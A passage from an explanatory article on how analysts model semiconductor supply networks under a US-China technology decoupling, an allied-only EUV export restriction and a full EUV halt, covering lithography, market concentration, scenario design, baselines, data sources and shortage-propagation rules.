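# Simulating a US-China technology decoupling and an allied-only EUV restriction in semiconductor supply networks

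## How advanced chips are made and which steps depend on a few suppliers

A semiconductor supply network consists of the firms and countries that make computer chips, and the goods and services they exchange. No country makes an advanced chip alone. An American company may design the chip, a Taiwanese factory may print its circuits using Dutch machines, and a Korean company may supply the memory used with it. Governments now use this division of labour against one another, and several already limit which chipmaking machines China can buy.

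Analysts model the supply network to estimate the effects of further restrictions. In a technology decoupling, the United States and China, with or without their partners, cut technology trade in both directions. Under an allied-only restriction, only buyers in a named group of allied countries may receive machines for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most precise way of mass-printing chip patterns. The extreme case is a full halt, in which the Netherlands stops all EUV exports, even to allies. The damage from each depends on which production steps it affects and how soon others could take over those steps.

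### From design to data centre

The American company Nvidia designs most accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* puts Nvidia's share of graphics processors for AI above 80%. Nvidia's engineers draw the circuits with specialised design software, mainly from American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence, and send the finished layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies.

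TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, makes almost all AI accelerators. Its leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators relied on its technology, and the OECD puts the company's share of contracts for the most advanced chips at 90%. The nearest alternatives, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States, are some way behind.

Chipmakers build circuits on a silicon wafer one layer at a time. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive resist, project a pattern onto the resist, develop it, and etch away the parts of the film left uncovered. Projecting the pattern is called lithography, and the Dutch company ASML is the dominant maker of the machines that do it. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, turning a blank wafer into finished chips takes up to six months and hundreds of steps.

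AI processors need fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. Only SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, an American company, sell it in quantity. These companies also buy EUV machines. According to *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*, investment in HBM and in DDR5, the current standard for ordinary server memory, drove ASML's memory business in 2025. Accelerators therefore depend on EUV for both their processors and their memory, so a model that links ASML only to TSMC will understate their exposure to an EUV restriction.

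Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into one accelerator. Specialist firms such as ASE, Amkor and JCET have long packaged simpler chips, but for accelerators TSMC does most of the packaging itself, using a process called CoWoS. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese (such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron), then mount the accelerators in servers together with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. The servers go to data centres. The American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest clouds, which rent out computing power on demand. Oracle and newer companies such as CoreWeave run smaller ones, and some AI developers own their servers.

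### EUV and DUV immersion

A lithography machine shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer, and shrinks the image onto the wafer. The Rayleigh criterion gives the finest detail it can print:

$$CD = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here $CD$, the critical dimension, is the width of the smallest printable feature, $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ is the numerical aperture (how well the optics gather and focus light), and $k_1$ is a factor that engineers push down by refining the process. The older method, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, uses light of 193 nanometres and keeps a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture to about 1.35. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres with an aperture of 0.33, or 0.55 in the newest models. With $k_1$ at 0.3 in both cases, the smallest feature comes to about 43 nanometres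 for DUV immersion and 12 for the standard EUV machine. (The "seven-nanometre" in the name of a chip generation is a label and does not measure any width on the chip.)

A chipmaker without EUV can still print features smaller than a single DUV exposure allows by splitting one layer's pattern across several masks and printing the parts in turn. Lines from the second exposure fall between lines from the first. Each added exposure needs its own coating, developing and etching, and takes up machine time that could have gone to another wafer. It must also align precisely with the earlier ones, because a small misalignment can ruin the chip.

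Suppose, for illustration, that a chip has 20 critical layers, that DUV needs three exposures per layer where EUV needs one, and that every extra exposure spoils 1% of the chips. The plant then makes 60 exposures instead of 20, and the 40 extra ones leave $0.99^{40}$, or about 67%, of the good chips that single exposures would have given. Real figures vary by plant, and chipmakers guard them closely. ASML says EUV reduces the number of masks and process steps and improves yield. It has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells the machines, but the direction of the effect follows from the process.

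DUV immersion can substitute for EUV, but at a higher cost. Ashley Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a guide to a Georgetown University database of chip suppliers, cites widespread reports that the Chinese foundry SMIC used DUV machines to make seven-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones. Most layers of even an advanced chip are coarse enough for DUV, so plants with EUV scanners use both and stop if their DUV scanners do.

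### Machines that last and goods that do not

A lithography machine is equipment that prints wafers for years after delivery, whereas each wafer becomes one batch of chips and each memory stack goes into one accelerator. A cut in the supply of machines therefore works quite differently from a cut in the supply of wafers or memory stacks, and every scenario for the chip trade depends on this difference.

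In another example with invented figures, a group of plants has 100 EUV machines and would have added 20 more over the coming year. If deliveries stop, the 100 machines keep running. At the end of the year, the plants have as much capacity as they started with, but a sixth less than in the baseline, which has no restriction. Buyers feel that loss later still, because chips from a new production line appear in shops more than a year after the lithography machine arrives, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. If the supply of HBM stops instead, packaging lines with two months of memory in stock stand still in the third month.

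ASML's machines can last for decades. The company estimates that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and it is redesigning parts to keep a model from the early 1990s running until at least 2035. But this record is weak evidence of how long an EUV machine would last without ASML's help, because most of those systems are DUV or older, many have moved to second owners with simpler needs, and EUV reached high-volume production only around 2018.

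ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new and 27 used lithography machines in 2025. Servicing and upgrading machines that customers already had brought in €8.2 billion of its €32.7 billion in revenue. According to its annual accounts, service and upgrade sales grew by 26.2% that year, about twice as fast as machine sales. Upgrades can add capacity to existing plants. The current standard EUV model handles 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than its predecessor, and ASML has been upgrading machines in customers' plants to match that rate. A ban on new machines alone is therefore much milder than one that also covers service.

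Accelerators are output for the chipmaker, gone once shipped, but equipment for the cloud company that installs them. They lose value quickly as better ones arrive, which Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, contrasts with the fibre-optic cable of the 1990s boom, which stayed useful for decades. Installed lithography machines and servers therefore soften a disruption at the two ends of the chain, while the stages between them have little to rely on except inventory.

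The cushions protect present output much better than growth, and buyers now want growth. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reported in October that ASML planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, but that customers were still raising their forecasts. A year of missing deliveries does more damage when the baseline is rising this fast than it would in a flat market.

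### Measuring concentration

Economists commonly measure how few suppliers a market has with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

$$HHI = \sum_i s_i^2$$

When shares are measured in per cent, a monopoly has an index of $100^2 = 10{,}000$ and ten equal firms have an index of 1,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index.

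Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics paper from the State University of New York, applies the index to the whole AI supply chain. Its score for HBM is easy to rebuild. Akimitsu gives the leader, SK hynix, about 57%. Wccftech, a hardware news site, relays an estimate by the market-research firm Counterpoint of 22% for Samsung in the third quarter of 2025, which leaves 21% for Micron:

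$$57^2 + 22^2 + 21^2 = 3{,}249 + 484 + 441 = 4{,}174$$

That is exactly Akimitsu's figure. One quarter earlier, Counterpoint Research put the three firms' shares at 62%, 17% and 21%, which gives an index of 4,574. The index moved by 400 points in three months with no firm entering or leaving, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Step | Leading share (Akimitsu) | HHI (Akimitsu) | Equal-sized firms | Check against other sources |
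|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 | OECD and ASML: no other seller |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 | OECD: little public data on shares |
| HBM | about 57% (SK hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 | OECD: over 50%; Counterpoint Research: 62% a quarter earlier |
| Design tools | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 | OECD: over 60% for three firms |
| Cloud | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 | OECD: over 60% for the top three |

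The scores for EUV, HBM and cloud are well supported. The packaging score of 8,100 is $90^2$, based on a single market tracker's estimate that TSMC holds 90% of the market. Akimitsu leaves small unnamed rivals out of the sum, but even if one competitor held all of the remaining 10%, the score would rise only to 8,200, so the weak point is the 90% estimate. Sources agree less closely on the design-tool shares. The OECD's three firms include Arm, a British company better known for licensing ready-made circuit designs.

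The index also depends on how the analyst defines the market. HBM is one kind of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. For the whole DRAM market in the third quarter of 2025, LaPedus, in *SK Hynix’ Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*, cites Counterpoint shares of 34% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung, 26% for Micron and 5% for CXMT, a Chinese firm. Those shares and a small Taiwanese one give an index of about 2,950. The broader market looks less concentrated, but an accelerator designed for HBM cannot use ordinary DRAM instead, so the HBM market is the right one here. For cloud services, the narrower markets are geographical. According to the OECD, competition authorities that looked at national or regional markets found shares of 40% to 62% for Amazon, which alone would add between 1,600 and 3,844 points to the index.

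Trade restrictions are better analyzed by country than by firm, because governments write the rules and their export controls bind every firm within reach, even firms that compete with each other. When firms are grouped by headquarters, the HBM shares above become 79% for South Korea and 21% for the United States, and the index rises from 4,174 to 6,682. The three big cloud providers are all American, which raises the cloud index from 1,410 to at least 3,969. The index rises most for design tools. Lin, with data from about 2021, puts the American share at 96%, so a market as concentrated as one with five equal firms scores above 9,200 by country.

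### When concentration makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step that one or a few suppliers control and that others need and cannot soon replace. The HHI measures only the control and has no term for the years a newcomer would need. Japanese firms hold 88% of the market for wafer-handling equipment, and that share alone adds more than 7,700 points to the index, close to the score for advanced packaging. Yet Lin describes this equipment as relatively simple and lists five other places that make it, including China, any of which might expand. Only one company makes EUV machines, and Nikon and Canon, the other two large lithography companies, have not brought one to market.

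Chinese, Taiwanese, Korean and European companies all hold meaningful shares of the chip design market despite the near-monopoly in design software. Lin points out that software and intellectual property are easier to transfer and use than machines are. A country that loses access to new versions of the software may keep working with old ones, though it is harder to say how long those would be adequate for the most advanced designs.

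A chokepoint can also do harm in two ways, by raising an input's price or by cutting off its supply. Akimitsu distinguishes the two using the standard result that a 1% rise in an input's price raises a product's unit cost by 1% multiplied by that input's share of the cost. If an input makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price adds roughly 0.1% to that cost, but losing the input altogether stops production. Akimitsu makes this argument about minerals such as gallium, and it fits them best. Memory makes up a far larger share of an accelerator's cost, and memory shortages do raise prices, which by the end of 2025 had reached levels that ASML describes as unseen in at least a decade.

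The index also ignores each supplier's dependence on other companies. ASML scores 10,000, but about 80% of the value of its parts and materials comes from its 5,100 outside suppliers. One of them, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, is irreplaceable. It is the sole source of the lenses and mirrors, and its capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. ASML tells its investors that it would in effect have to stop doing business if Zeiss could not deliver for a prolonged period. ASML's customers also need a separate machine to coat each wafer with resist before a scanner can expose it, and two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, make 96% of those machines by Lin's figures. A German company therefore has some control over the production of EUV machines, and Japanese companies have some control over their use, but the index assigns all of this control to ASML, a Dutch company.

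## How a trade restriction is written as a scenario

"The Netherlands restricts EUV exports" is too vague to simulate. The analyst has to specify which shipments stop, when they stop and for how long, and what trade would have looked like without the restriction. These assumptions make up the scenario, and the model calculates what would follow if they were true, without predicting that they will be.

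Unlike a scenario, a forecast is a claim about what is likely to happen. The two are easy to confuse because the same description of 2029 can serve as either. Teer (2025), in *Semiconductors*, a policy paper from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, separates them by describing four futures for technology controls and then asking people from the European chip industry how likely each one is. In a wargame, players take the parts of governments and companies and choose their moves in turn, so nobody fixes the course of events beforehand. Wargames are good at revealing responses that an analyst would have missed, but two rounds of play differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the restriction. In a scenario, the analyst can hold everything else constant.

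A scenario written for a model must also leave out the results the model is meant to compute. *The Geopolitics of the AI Relevant Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Schaub, Sreedharan and Zhang, 2024) derives four scenarios for 2040 from 100 factors. In one of them, "Instability", the supply chain has collapsed amid global conflict and the world is in a depression. This scenario may help a ministry think about strategy, but it cannot show whether a restriction would cause a collapse, because it already assumes one.

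### What the analyst has to specify

The effect of a trade restriction depends heavily on which governments take part. In October 2022 the United States stopped selling China certain advanced chipmaking tools. China would probably have needed decades to replace them alone, but might have needed only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A model in which the United States acts alone must therefore include the rival suppliers and an assumption about whether they help China replace the American tools.

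It also matters whether a rule lists the excluded buyers or the permitted ones, because a list of permitted buyers shuts out every country it doesn't name. *Structural Consequences of Policy-Based Interventions on the Global Supply Chain Network* (Karbevska, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests three trade policies, written as rules on the links between 18,833 companies in the electric-vehicle industry. When North American firms had to replace their Chinese suppliers with suppliers from any other country, 13 products had no alternative source. When they could buy only within the United States, Canada and Mexico, 503 products had none. The corresponding numbers for European firms were 14 and 552. These policies restrict whom a firm may buy from, while the allied-only restriction limits whom ASML may sell to, but the same difference arises. The numbers are rough. Karbevska and colleagues describe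 their results as extreme cases, and they count a product as replaceable if another eligible supplier exists, even if that supplier has no spare capacity.

"Allied" has no fixed meaning either. The same study uses the US three-tier country list for AI chip exports, with South Korea and Taiwan in the most trusted tier, much of Eastern Europe and Latin America in the middle, and China and Russia at the bottom. The Trump administration has since rescinded the rule that set those tiers but kept the ban on exporting leading AI chips to the bottom tier. Defining "allied" as NATO membership would exclude Taiwan and South Korea, home to TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix, and an allied-only restriction would then come close to a full halt.

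A rule can also depend on a plant's location or on who owns it. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) reports that foreign companies owned more than 40% of the chipmaking capacity in China around 2020. A Korean-owned plant in China could receive a machine under a rule based on ownership but not under one based on location.

Khan, writing for a research centre at Georgetown University, also lists separate options for what a "chip control" might cover: lithography machines alone, all other hard-to-replace equipment, both together, materials such as photomasks and resists, design software and licensed circuit designs, finished chips, and cloud computing. Controls on equipment slow the building of chip plants, controls on software can slow design, and controls on chips and cloud services limit what China can do with computing power. Existing machines and stocks of materials soften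 and delay the effect of controls on equipment and materials, but a company that rents computing power loses access as soon as the provider closes its account.

The term "EUV" covers new machines, spare parts, servicing and software updates. If a scenario stops all four, the machines already installed wear down, and the analyst has to assume how fast.

Some modellers write such choices as settings. *Modeling the Path of Structural Strategic Deterrence* (2025), a simulation of Chinese controls on rare earths aimed at the American arms industry, describes each policy by its scope, duration and technical level. The scope may be all rare earths, a few key elements, or a wider group that includes gallium and germanium. The controls last three, five or ten years, and the technical level has four values. That gives 36 possible policies, or 72 if each can start at once or in phases. A modeller can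 then change one setting and leave the others alone. The choice between a sudden and a phased start matters because buyers who see a ban coming will stock up.

These settings leave out enforcement, which can matter as much as scope. Suppose a link carried 1,000 accelerators a month and a ban stops 80% of them. The other 200 still arrive each month, perhaps through a third country, so after two years the buyer has 4,800 accelerators that a fully enforced ban would have blocked. The industry representatives in Teer's workshop regarded such detours, for instance through Southeast Asia, as a weakness of even the strictest controls. They were more confident that European companies would obey American rules, even if the European Commission urged them not to. The companies depend on American customers, technology and dollars, and fines or prosecution would do them too much harm.

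Finally, the scenario needs to include China's response. China has already restricted exports of gallium, germanium and heavy rare earths, and it keeps a list of "unreliable" foreign firms that it can cut off from Chinese supplies. The analyst can fix a response in advance ("China stops gallium exports in month three") or give a rule for when it happens. The response also includes developing substitutes for restricted goods. One participant in the workshop expected China to produce its own EUV machines within ten years. The analyst has to make an assumption about this in a scenario that runs to 2040, but can probably ignore it in one that runs to 2028.

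### Four futures without numbers

Teer's four futures show how fully prose alone can specify these items. All are set in January 2029, at the end of President Trump's second term.

In "An Extraterritorial Patchwork", the United States acts alone, using measures such as the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. By 2027 it has stopped European companies from selling older equipment and spare parts to China and from servicing DUV immersion machines there. In "Fortress Europe", the EU sets up its own agency to decide on exports. When Washington tries to ban servicing in late 2028, the EU encourages companies to ignore the ban. In "CoCom2.0", named after the committee through which Western countries kept technology from the Soviet Union, most EU members, the United States and Asian partners join together in late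 2027. Within months they block nearly every kind of technology that they had denied Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. In "A US–China Grand Bargain", a trade deal in late 2026 leads Washington to drop the controls it has added since January 2025.

The scenario texts specify who restricts which goods and when, but they give no quantities. Chinese retaliation appears only in a survey question about how vulnerable Europe would be to it. Teer used the Delphi method instead of a model, so experts answered the same questions anonymously before and after a discussion. Thirteen representatives of ten European companies and research organisations met in April 2025. The nine who completed the final survey rated the likelihood of each scenario from 0 to 10, with averages of 7.89 for the Patchwork, 4.89 for the Grand Bargain, 3.44 for CoCom2.0 and 3.22 for Fortress Europe.

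Those four scores are better read as a ranking than as probabilities, because they add up to 194% and the four regimes could hardly all exist at once. The group was also small, and its members work for companies that the controls would hurt. The discussion changed some minds, and the average score for how well the Patchwork would hold back China's armed forces fell from 5.9 to 4.44. No regime scored above 5.11 for effectiveness against either China's military or its industry.

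A modeller could translate much of this directly. For example, the CoCom2.0 ban on servicing DUV immersion machines in China becomes a missing link from the Netherlands to China for the good "DUV servicing", starting in early 2028. The prose omits the number of machines affected and how long they would run without servicing. Several participants thought that China would learn to run them without ASML, but gave no date. The set also has no scenario with a full halt, and CoCom2.0, the closest to a technology decoupling, cuts trade in only one direction.

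### The three restrictions as missing links

A network model stores trade as a list of links. Each link can be written as $(i, j, g)$, meaning that country $i$ supplies good $g$ to buyers in another country $j$. Let $L_0$ be the links in the baseline and $R$ the links that a restriction forbids. The links that trade actually loses are those in both sets:

$$L_0 \cap R$$

The three restrictions forbid the following sets:

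$$R_{\text{full}} = \{(i,j,g) : i = \text{Netherlands},\; g \in \text{EUV}\}$$

$$R_{\text{allied}} = \{(i,j,g) : i = \text{Netherlands},\; j \notin A,\; g \in \text{EUV}\}$$

$$R_{\text{dec}} = \{(i,j,g) : g \in T,\; (i \in U, j \in C) \text{ or } (i \in C, j \in U)\}$$

Here $A$ is the list of allied countries, $U$ is the United States and any partners, $C$ is China and any partners, and $T$ is the list of technologies on which the two sides cut trade. "EUV" stands for whichever of machines, parts, servicing and software the scenario covers.

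The full halt bans everything that the allied-only restriction bans, and more. A technology decoupling does not necessarily include all the bans in either of the other two scenarios, or fall entirely within them. If the Netherlands does not take part, a decoupling may leave every EUV link intact and still cut many links in software, materials, chips and cloud services. An analyst therefore cannot rank the three scenarios by severity before running them.

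| | Full halt | Allied-only restriction | Technology decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who restricts | The Netherlands | The Netherlands, perhaps under American pressure | The United States and China, with or without partners |
| Buyers cut off | All foreign buyers | Buyers outside the named group | Each side's buyers of the other's technology |
| Goods | EUV machines, with or without parts, servicing and software | The same | Software, equipment, materials, chips, cloud services |
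| Start and duration | For the analyst to set | For the analyst to set | For the analyst to set, possibly step by step |
| Enforcement | Easy, with one seller of a very large machine | Easy for new machines, harder for parts and resale | Hard, because chips are small and cloud access is remote |
| Main responses | Allied pressure on the Netherlands, longer use of old machines | Chinese work on its own machines, retaliation in materials | New suppliers on both sides, trade through third countries |
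| Links lost against today's trade | Every EUV link | Few or none | Many, in both directions |

Decoupling is the hardest of the three to write down correctly, because goods do not always leave from the country whose rules govern them. At the end of 2025, the Chinese company ByteDance planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026 if the US government allowed the sale. Nvidia is American, but TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan. If a model records only physical shipments, the forbidden link starts in Taiwan, and a rule that deletes links from the United States to China will not remove it. For this reason, Khan lists chips made abroad with controlled equipment or software as a separate option. Each link in the network therefore also needs a label for the origin of its technology.

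### The choice of baseline

China already has no access to EUV machines. *The European front of the war over microchips* (2023), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, explains that the Dutch government has required a licence to export them since 2019, which has in effect stopped sales to China. The Netherlands-to-China link for EUV machines is therefore in $R_{\text{allied}}$ but not in today's $L_0$. If the allied list includes Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the other places where chipmakers now install these machines, an allied-only restriction removes almost no existing links.

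The same restriction has a large effect when compared with free trade. As an invented example, suppose ASML sells all 50 EUV machines it can build each year, and China would buy 10 if it could.

| | Machines to allied buyers | Machines to China |
|---|---|---|
| Today's trade | 50 | 0 |
| Free trade | 40 | 10 |
| Allied-only restriction | 50 | 0 |
| Full halt | 0 | 0 |

Compared with today's trade, the allied-only restriction changes neither China's machine count nor the allied buyers'. Compared with free trade, it moves 10 machines from China to allied buyers, who gain as long as ASML cannot build enough for everyone. Under the full halt, allied buyers lose 50 machines compared with today's trade and 40 compared with free trade, so the choice of baseline matters much less in that scenario.

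Both baselines are legitimate, but they suit different questions. An analyst estimating what a new law would do next year should compare it with today's trade. Estimating how seven years of controls have affected China requires a free-trade baseline, which the analyst has to construct because nobody observed how many machines China would have bought after 2019 without the controls, or how much less it would have spent on developing its own. It is a mistake to measure an effect against free trade and then present it as the effect of a new law. Even Teer's Grand Bargain is not free trade, because it rolls controls back only to January 2025, when the EUV ban was already in force.

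The result would be different for older machines. In the third quarter of 2025, China accounted for 42% of ASML's system sales, and more than 90% of the Chinese orders were for DUV, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. An allied-only restriction that covers DUV immersion as well as EUV would remove a large flow from today's trade. The MATCH Act, a US bill that would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, could have this effect. TechInsights' analyst newsletter, *The Chip Insider*, has sketched prose scenarios of how ASML, the Netherlands and the EU might react to the bill.

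A scenario that lasts several years also needs a baseline that changes over time, usually drawn from a list of chip plants under construction. Such lists are often wrong. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, a study from December 2025, names stalled plants that a commercial database once listed as very likely to open. The chipmaker ams-OSRAM, for example, began an expansion in Malaysia in 2022 and scaled it back in 2024. If a baseline includes a plant that will never be finished, the model will count its missing output as a loss caused by the restriction.

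### Where the links come from

The set $L_0$ has to come from data, and no single source contains what the three scenarios require.

Rabobank's *Mapping global supply chains* uses BACI, a database of trade between some 200 countries in about 5,000 product classes, to trace chips through their stages of production. But these classes are too broad for the EUV scenarios, because EUV machines, DUV machines and etching tools all fall under one six-digit customs code, 8486.20. Customs data also record where goods cross a border, not who needs them. Miller (2025), in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, points out that they miss chips inside imported cars and phones, and that much of the $40 billion of chips the United States imports each year is American-made chips returning from packaging abroad. In a decoupling model, those returning chips would look like dependence on foreign factories.

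Input-output tables show how much each industry buys from every other, including services that never pass through customs. Their nodes are whole sectors, as in Rabobank's *Network effects of a shock to the semiconductor industry*. Newer OECD tables separate semiconductors from the rest of information technology. But a full halt in EUV exports still appears in such a model as a small fall in Dutch machinery exports, and the model does not capture that these machines are irreplaceable.

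Experts can add that knowledge by hand. Khan's list of chokepoints, for example, distinguishes EUV from other lithography. But such lists go out of date. Khan wrote in January 2021 that China's most advanced production was a small amount of 14-nanometre chips, and SMIC has since reached 7 nanometres. Newer work can also repeat old figures, as when Akimitsu's 2026 paper relies on a 2021 study for its statement that Taiwan has 92% of leading-edge logic production. No expert list is complete, either. Marciniak notes that some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals, and a short list of chokepoints omits nearly all of them.

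The OECD used three databases of individual plants, from two commercial providers, and found inconsistencies among them. Samsung's website lists logic processes at 3, 4, 5 and 7 nanometres, the range in which EUV matters most. For Samsung, the database of the industry association SEMI shows only the 3-nanometre process, and one from TechInsights shows 3 and 5. The SEMI database also gives only one feature size per plant, often the finest, so it tends to overstate advanced capacity. The OECD thinks its estimates for China are probably below the true capacity. Its published figures are totals by country, so other researchers cannot use them to build a network of plants.

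A newer approach uses language models to identify relationships between companies from their websites. Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, started with 21,245 semiconductor companies in a business register, of which 8,538 had a website. They collected archived copies of the sites from 2015 to 2025 and kept pages that linked to another company on the list. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then classified the relationship between each pair of companies as supply, ownership, partnership or unclear. Processing about 200,000 pages cost around $130. The resulting network has more than 1,300 firms, 999 of them joined by 3,407 supply links.

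The researchers checked the method against 100 pages that people had read. When the model reported a business relationship, it was right 88% of the time, and it found 70% of the relationships that were there. They also compared the network with S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. Among the 493 firms that appear in both, the commercial data have 3,031 supply links and the web data 1,692, but only 380 are the same. That is 2.3 times as many as chance would produce, so both sources reflect something real. It also means that each misses a great deal. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two incomplete counts, and the same arithmetic gives a rough total here:

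$$\frac{3{,}031 \times 1{,}692}{380} \approx 13{,}500$$

The two sources together list 4,343 different links, about a third of the estimated total. The method assumes that a link's chance of appearing in one source does not depend on whether it appears in the other. But both sources favour large, well-known firms, which would make the true total higher than the estimate, while any false links in the web data would make it lower.

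TSMC was missing from the web archive, so Köse and colleagues had to add it from its own press releases. All of Samsung appears under one web address, so the network does not distinguish a plant in South Korea from one in China. A rule based on location needs that distinction. The links also have no volumes. The network does cover a decade, and it shows a sharp fall in links between Chinese and American firms in 2024 and 2025. Trade is therefore already partly decoupled, and an analyst who uses the 2022 links as a baseline will overstate what a new decoupling would cut.

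In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) cover the other end of the chain, from chips to AI developers and their customers. They began with 36 companies that provide AI models, searched Google for news of each company's deals month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, the network has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, which include investments and partnerships as well as supplies. Of 50 relationships they checked, 45 were correct on every point, one had the wrong status, and four had sources the researchers could no longer check.

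The accuracy is therefore good, but coverage depends on where the search began. The searches were in English, from San Francisco, and centred on AI developers, so firms far upstream appear only when the news mentions them with a firm closer to those developers. The links record reported relationships, not quantities. When Cen and colleagues ranked companies in AI computing by their links to other clusters of the network, Nvidia came first with 165 and TSMC eighth with 27, behind OpenAI. ASML was not in the top ten. Yet TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's accelerators and cannot make them without ASML, so a model that ranked chokepoints by number of links would misidentify them.

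These gaps are manageable for the two EUV scenarios because there is one seller and a handful of buyers, so an analyst can map the important links by hand from company reports. A technology decoupling affects thousands of firms, and public sources do not record most of their links, so modellers have to use sectors or country-wide averages instead.

### The nearest thing to a joint simulation

No study published by early December 2026 appears to simulate the full halt, the allied-only restriction and a technology decoupling on one network. The closest is Semi-Sim, a simulated chip supply chain introduced in *From Topology to Trajectory* (2026). It has seven links and six nodes, including ASML and TSMC. Over 30 turns, an AI agent adjusts its purchases while a language model imposes export bans and manufacturing sanctions without warning. A later version, in *ReflectiChain* (2026), has ten nodes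 and about 30 links, each with a capacity, a delay and a chance of disruption. Its nodes are three suppliers, two manufacturers, two distributors and three retailers, with no separate stage for memory, packaging or cloud computing.

Semi-Sim is closer to a wargame than to a set of scenarios. It is designed to test how well AI agents plan under uncertainty, so the bans have to come as a surprise. To compare the three restrictions, a modeller would have to replace the surprise bans with a fixed list of forbidden links for each restriction, add the missing stages, and start every run from the same baseline.

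## How models pass a disruption from lithography to cloud

To calculate losses from a list of forbidden links, a model also needs a rule for how plants respond to shortages, such as what a packaging plant does when memory stops arriving. For the same shortage, one rule can produce a loss ten times as large as another.

Modellers mostly use four kinds of rules. They assume each product needs fixed amounts of its inputs, let buyers substitute at a cost, delete countries or links from a trade network, or spread a risk score from supplier to buyer.

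### Output limited by the scarcest input

The simplest rule treats production as a recipe. Economists name it after Wassily Leontief, a pioneer of input-output tables. If firm $i$ needs $A_{ij}$ units of input $j$ for each unit it makes, and has $S_{ij}$ units available, its highest possible output is

$$x_i = \min_j \frac{S_{ij}}{A_{ij}}$$

Suppose an accelerator needs one processor and eight memory stacks, and a packaging plant has 1,000 processors and 6,000 stacks. The stacks are enough for only 750 accelerators, so 250 processors go unused, and adding more processors would not increase output.

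Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, extend the recipe to a whole network. Their algorithm starts from normal trade flows and cuts the output of the disrupted producers. For each customer, it then works out how much of every input still arrives and lowers output to the smallest share:

$$\frac{\text{new output}}{\text{old output}} = \min_g \frac{\text{units of input } g \text{ still arriving}}{\text{units of input } g \text{ before}}$$

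A producer that falls short cuts deliveries to all its customers by the same percentage, and the calculation repeats until the results stop changing. Prices, workers and suppliers are held fixed, so the model describes the short run, before anyone has found a new supplier.

A buyer with several suppliers of an input loses less when one supplier's output falls. If SK hynix, with about 57% of the HBM market, lost half its output, total HBM supply would fall by 28.5%, and so would the accelerator output of a buyer that sources from the three makers in proportion to their market shares. The algorithm assumes that Samsung and Micron keep delivering the same amount as before and do not make up the difference. Loops in the network can undo some of this protection. Lithography machines contain chips, for example, so a chip shortage can reduce the supply of machines that make chips.

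*Beyond Firms and Industries* (2024) uses the same kind of recipe but treats failure as all or nothing. A plant that loses suppliers either keeps working or, with some probability, shuts down for the rest of the simulation. This suits a factory destroyed by an earthquake better than one that receives 70% of the memory chips it needs.

Applied carelessly to lithography, the recipe gives an absurd result. If the model lists new EUV machines as an ingredient of chips, a month without deliveries becomes a month without chips, although every installed machine is still running. Machines have to enter the model as capacity:

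$$x_i(t) \le c\,K_i(t), \qquad K_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)K_i(t) + M_i(t)$$

Here $K$ is the number of installed machines, $c$ the output each one allows, $M$ the number of new machines delivered, and $\delta$ the share of installed machines that stops working each period. When deliveries stop, $M$ falls to zero at once, but $K$ falls only by the share $\delta$ each period.

### How stocks delay a loss

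Inputs that a plant uses up, such as memory stacks, need a different equation. Hamid, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *A differentiable model of supply-chain shocks*, let each firm produce the smallest of what its customers order, what its capacity allows and what its stocks allow. The stock of each input then changes by

$$S_{ij}(t) = S_{ij}(t-1) + Z_{ij}(t) - A_{ij}\,x_i(t)$$

where $Z_{ij}$ is the amount delivered.

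In an example with invented figures, a packaging plant makes 100 accelerators a month and keeps enough memory in stock for another 100. Its customer, a server maker, installs 100 accelerators a month and keeps 50 in reserve. Memory deliveries then fall by 40% and stay there. The table counts memory in sets, each enough for one accelerator.

| Month | Memory delivered | Memory left in stock | Accelerators made | Accelerators left in stock | Accelerators installed |
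|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
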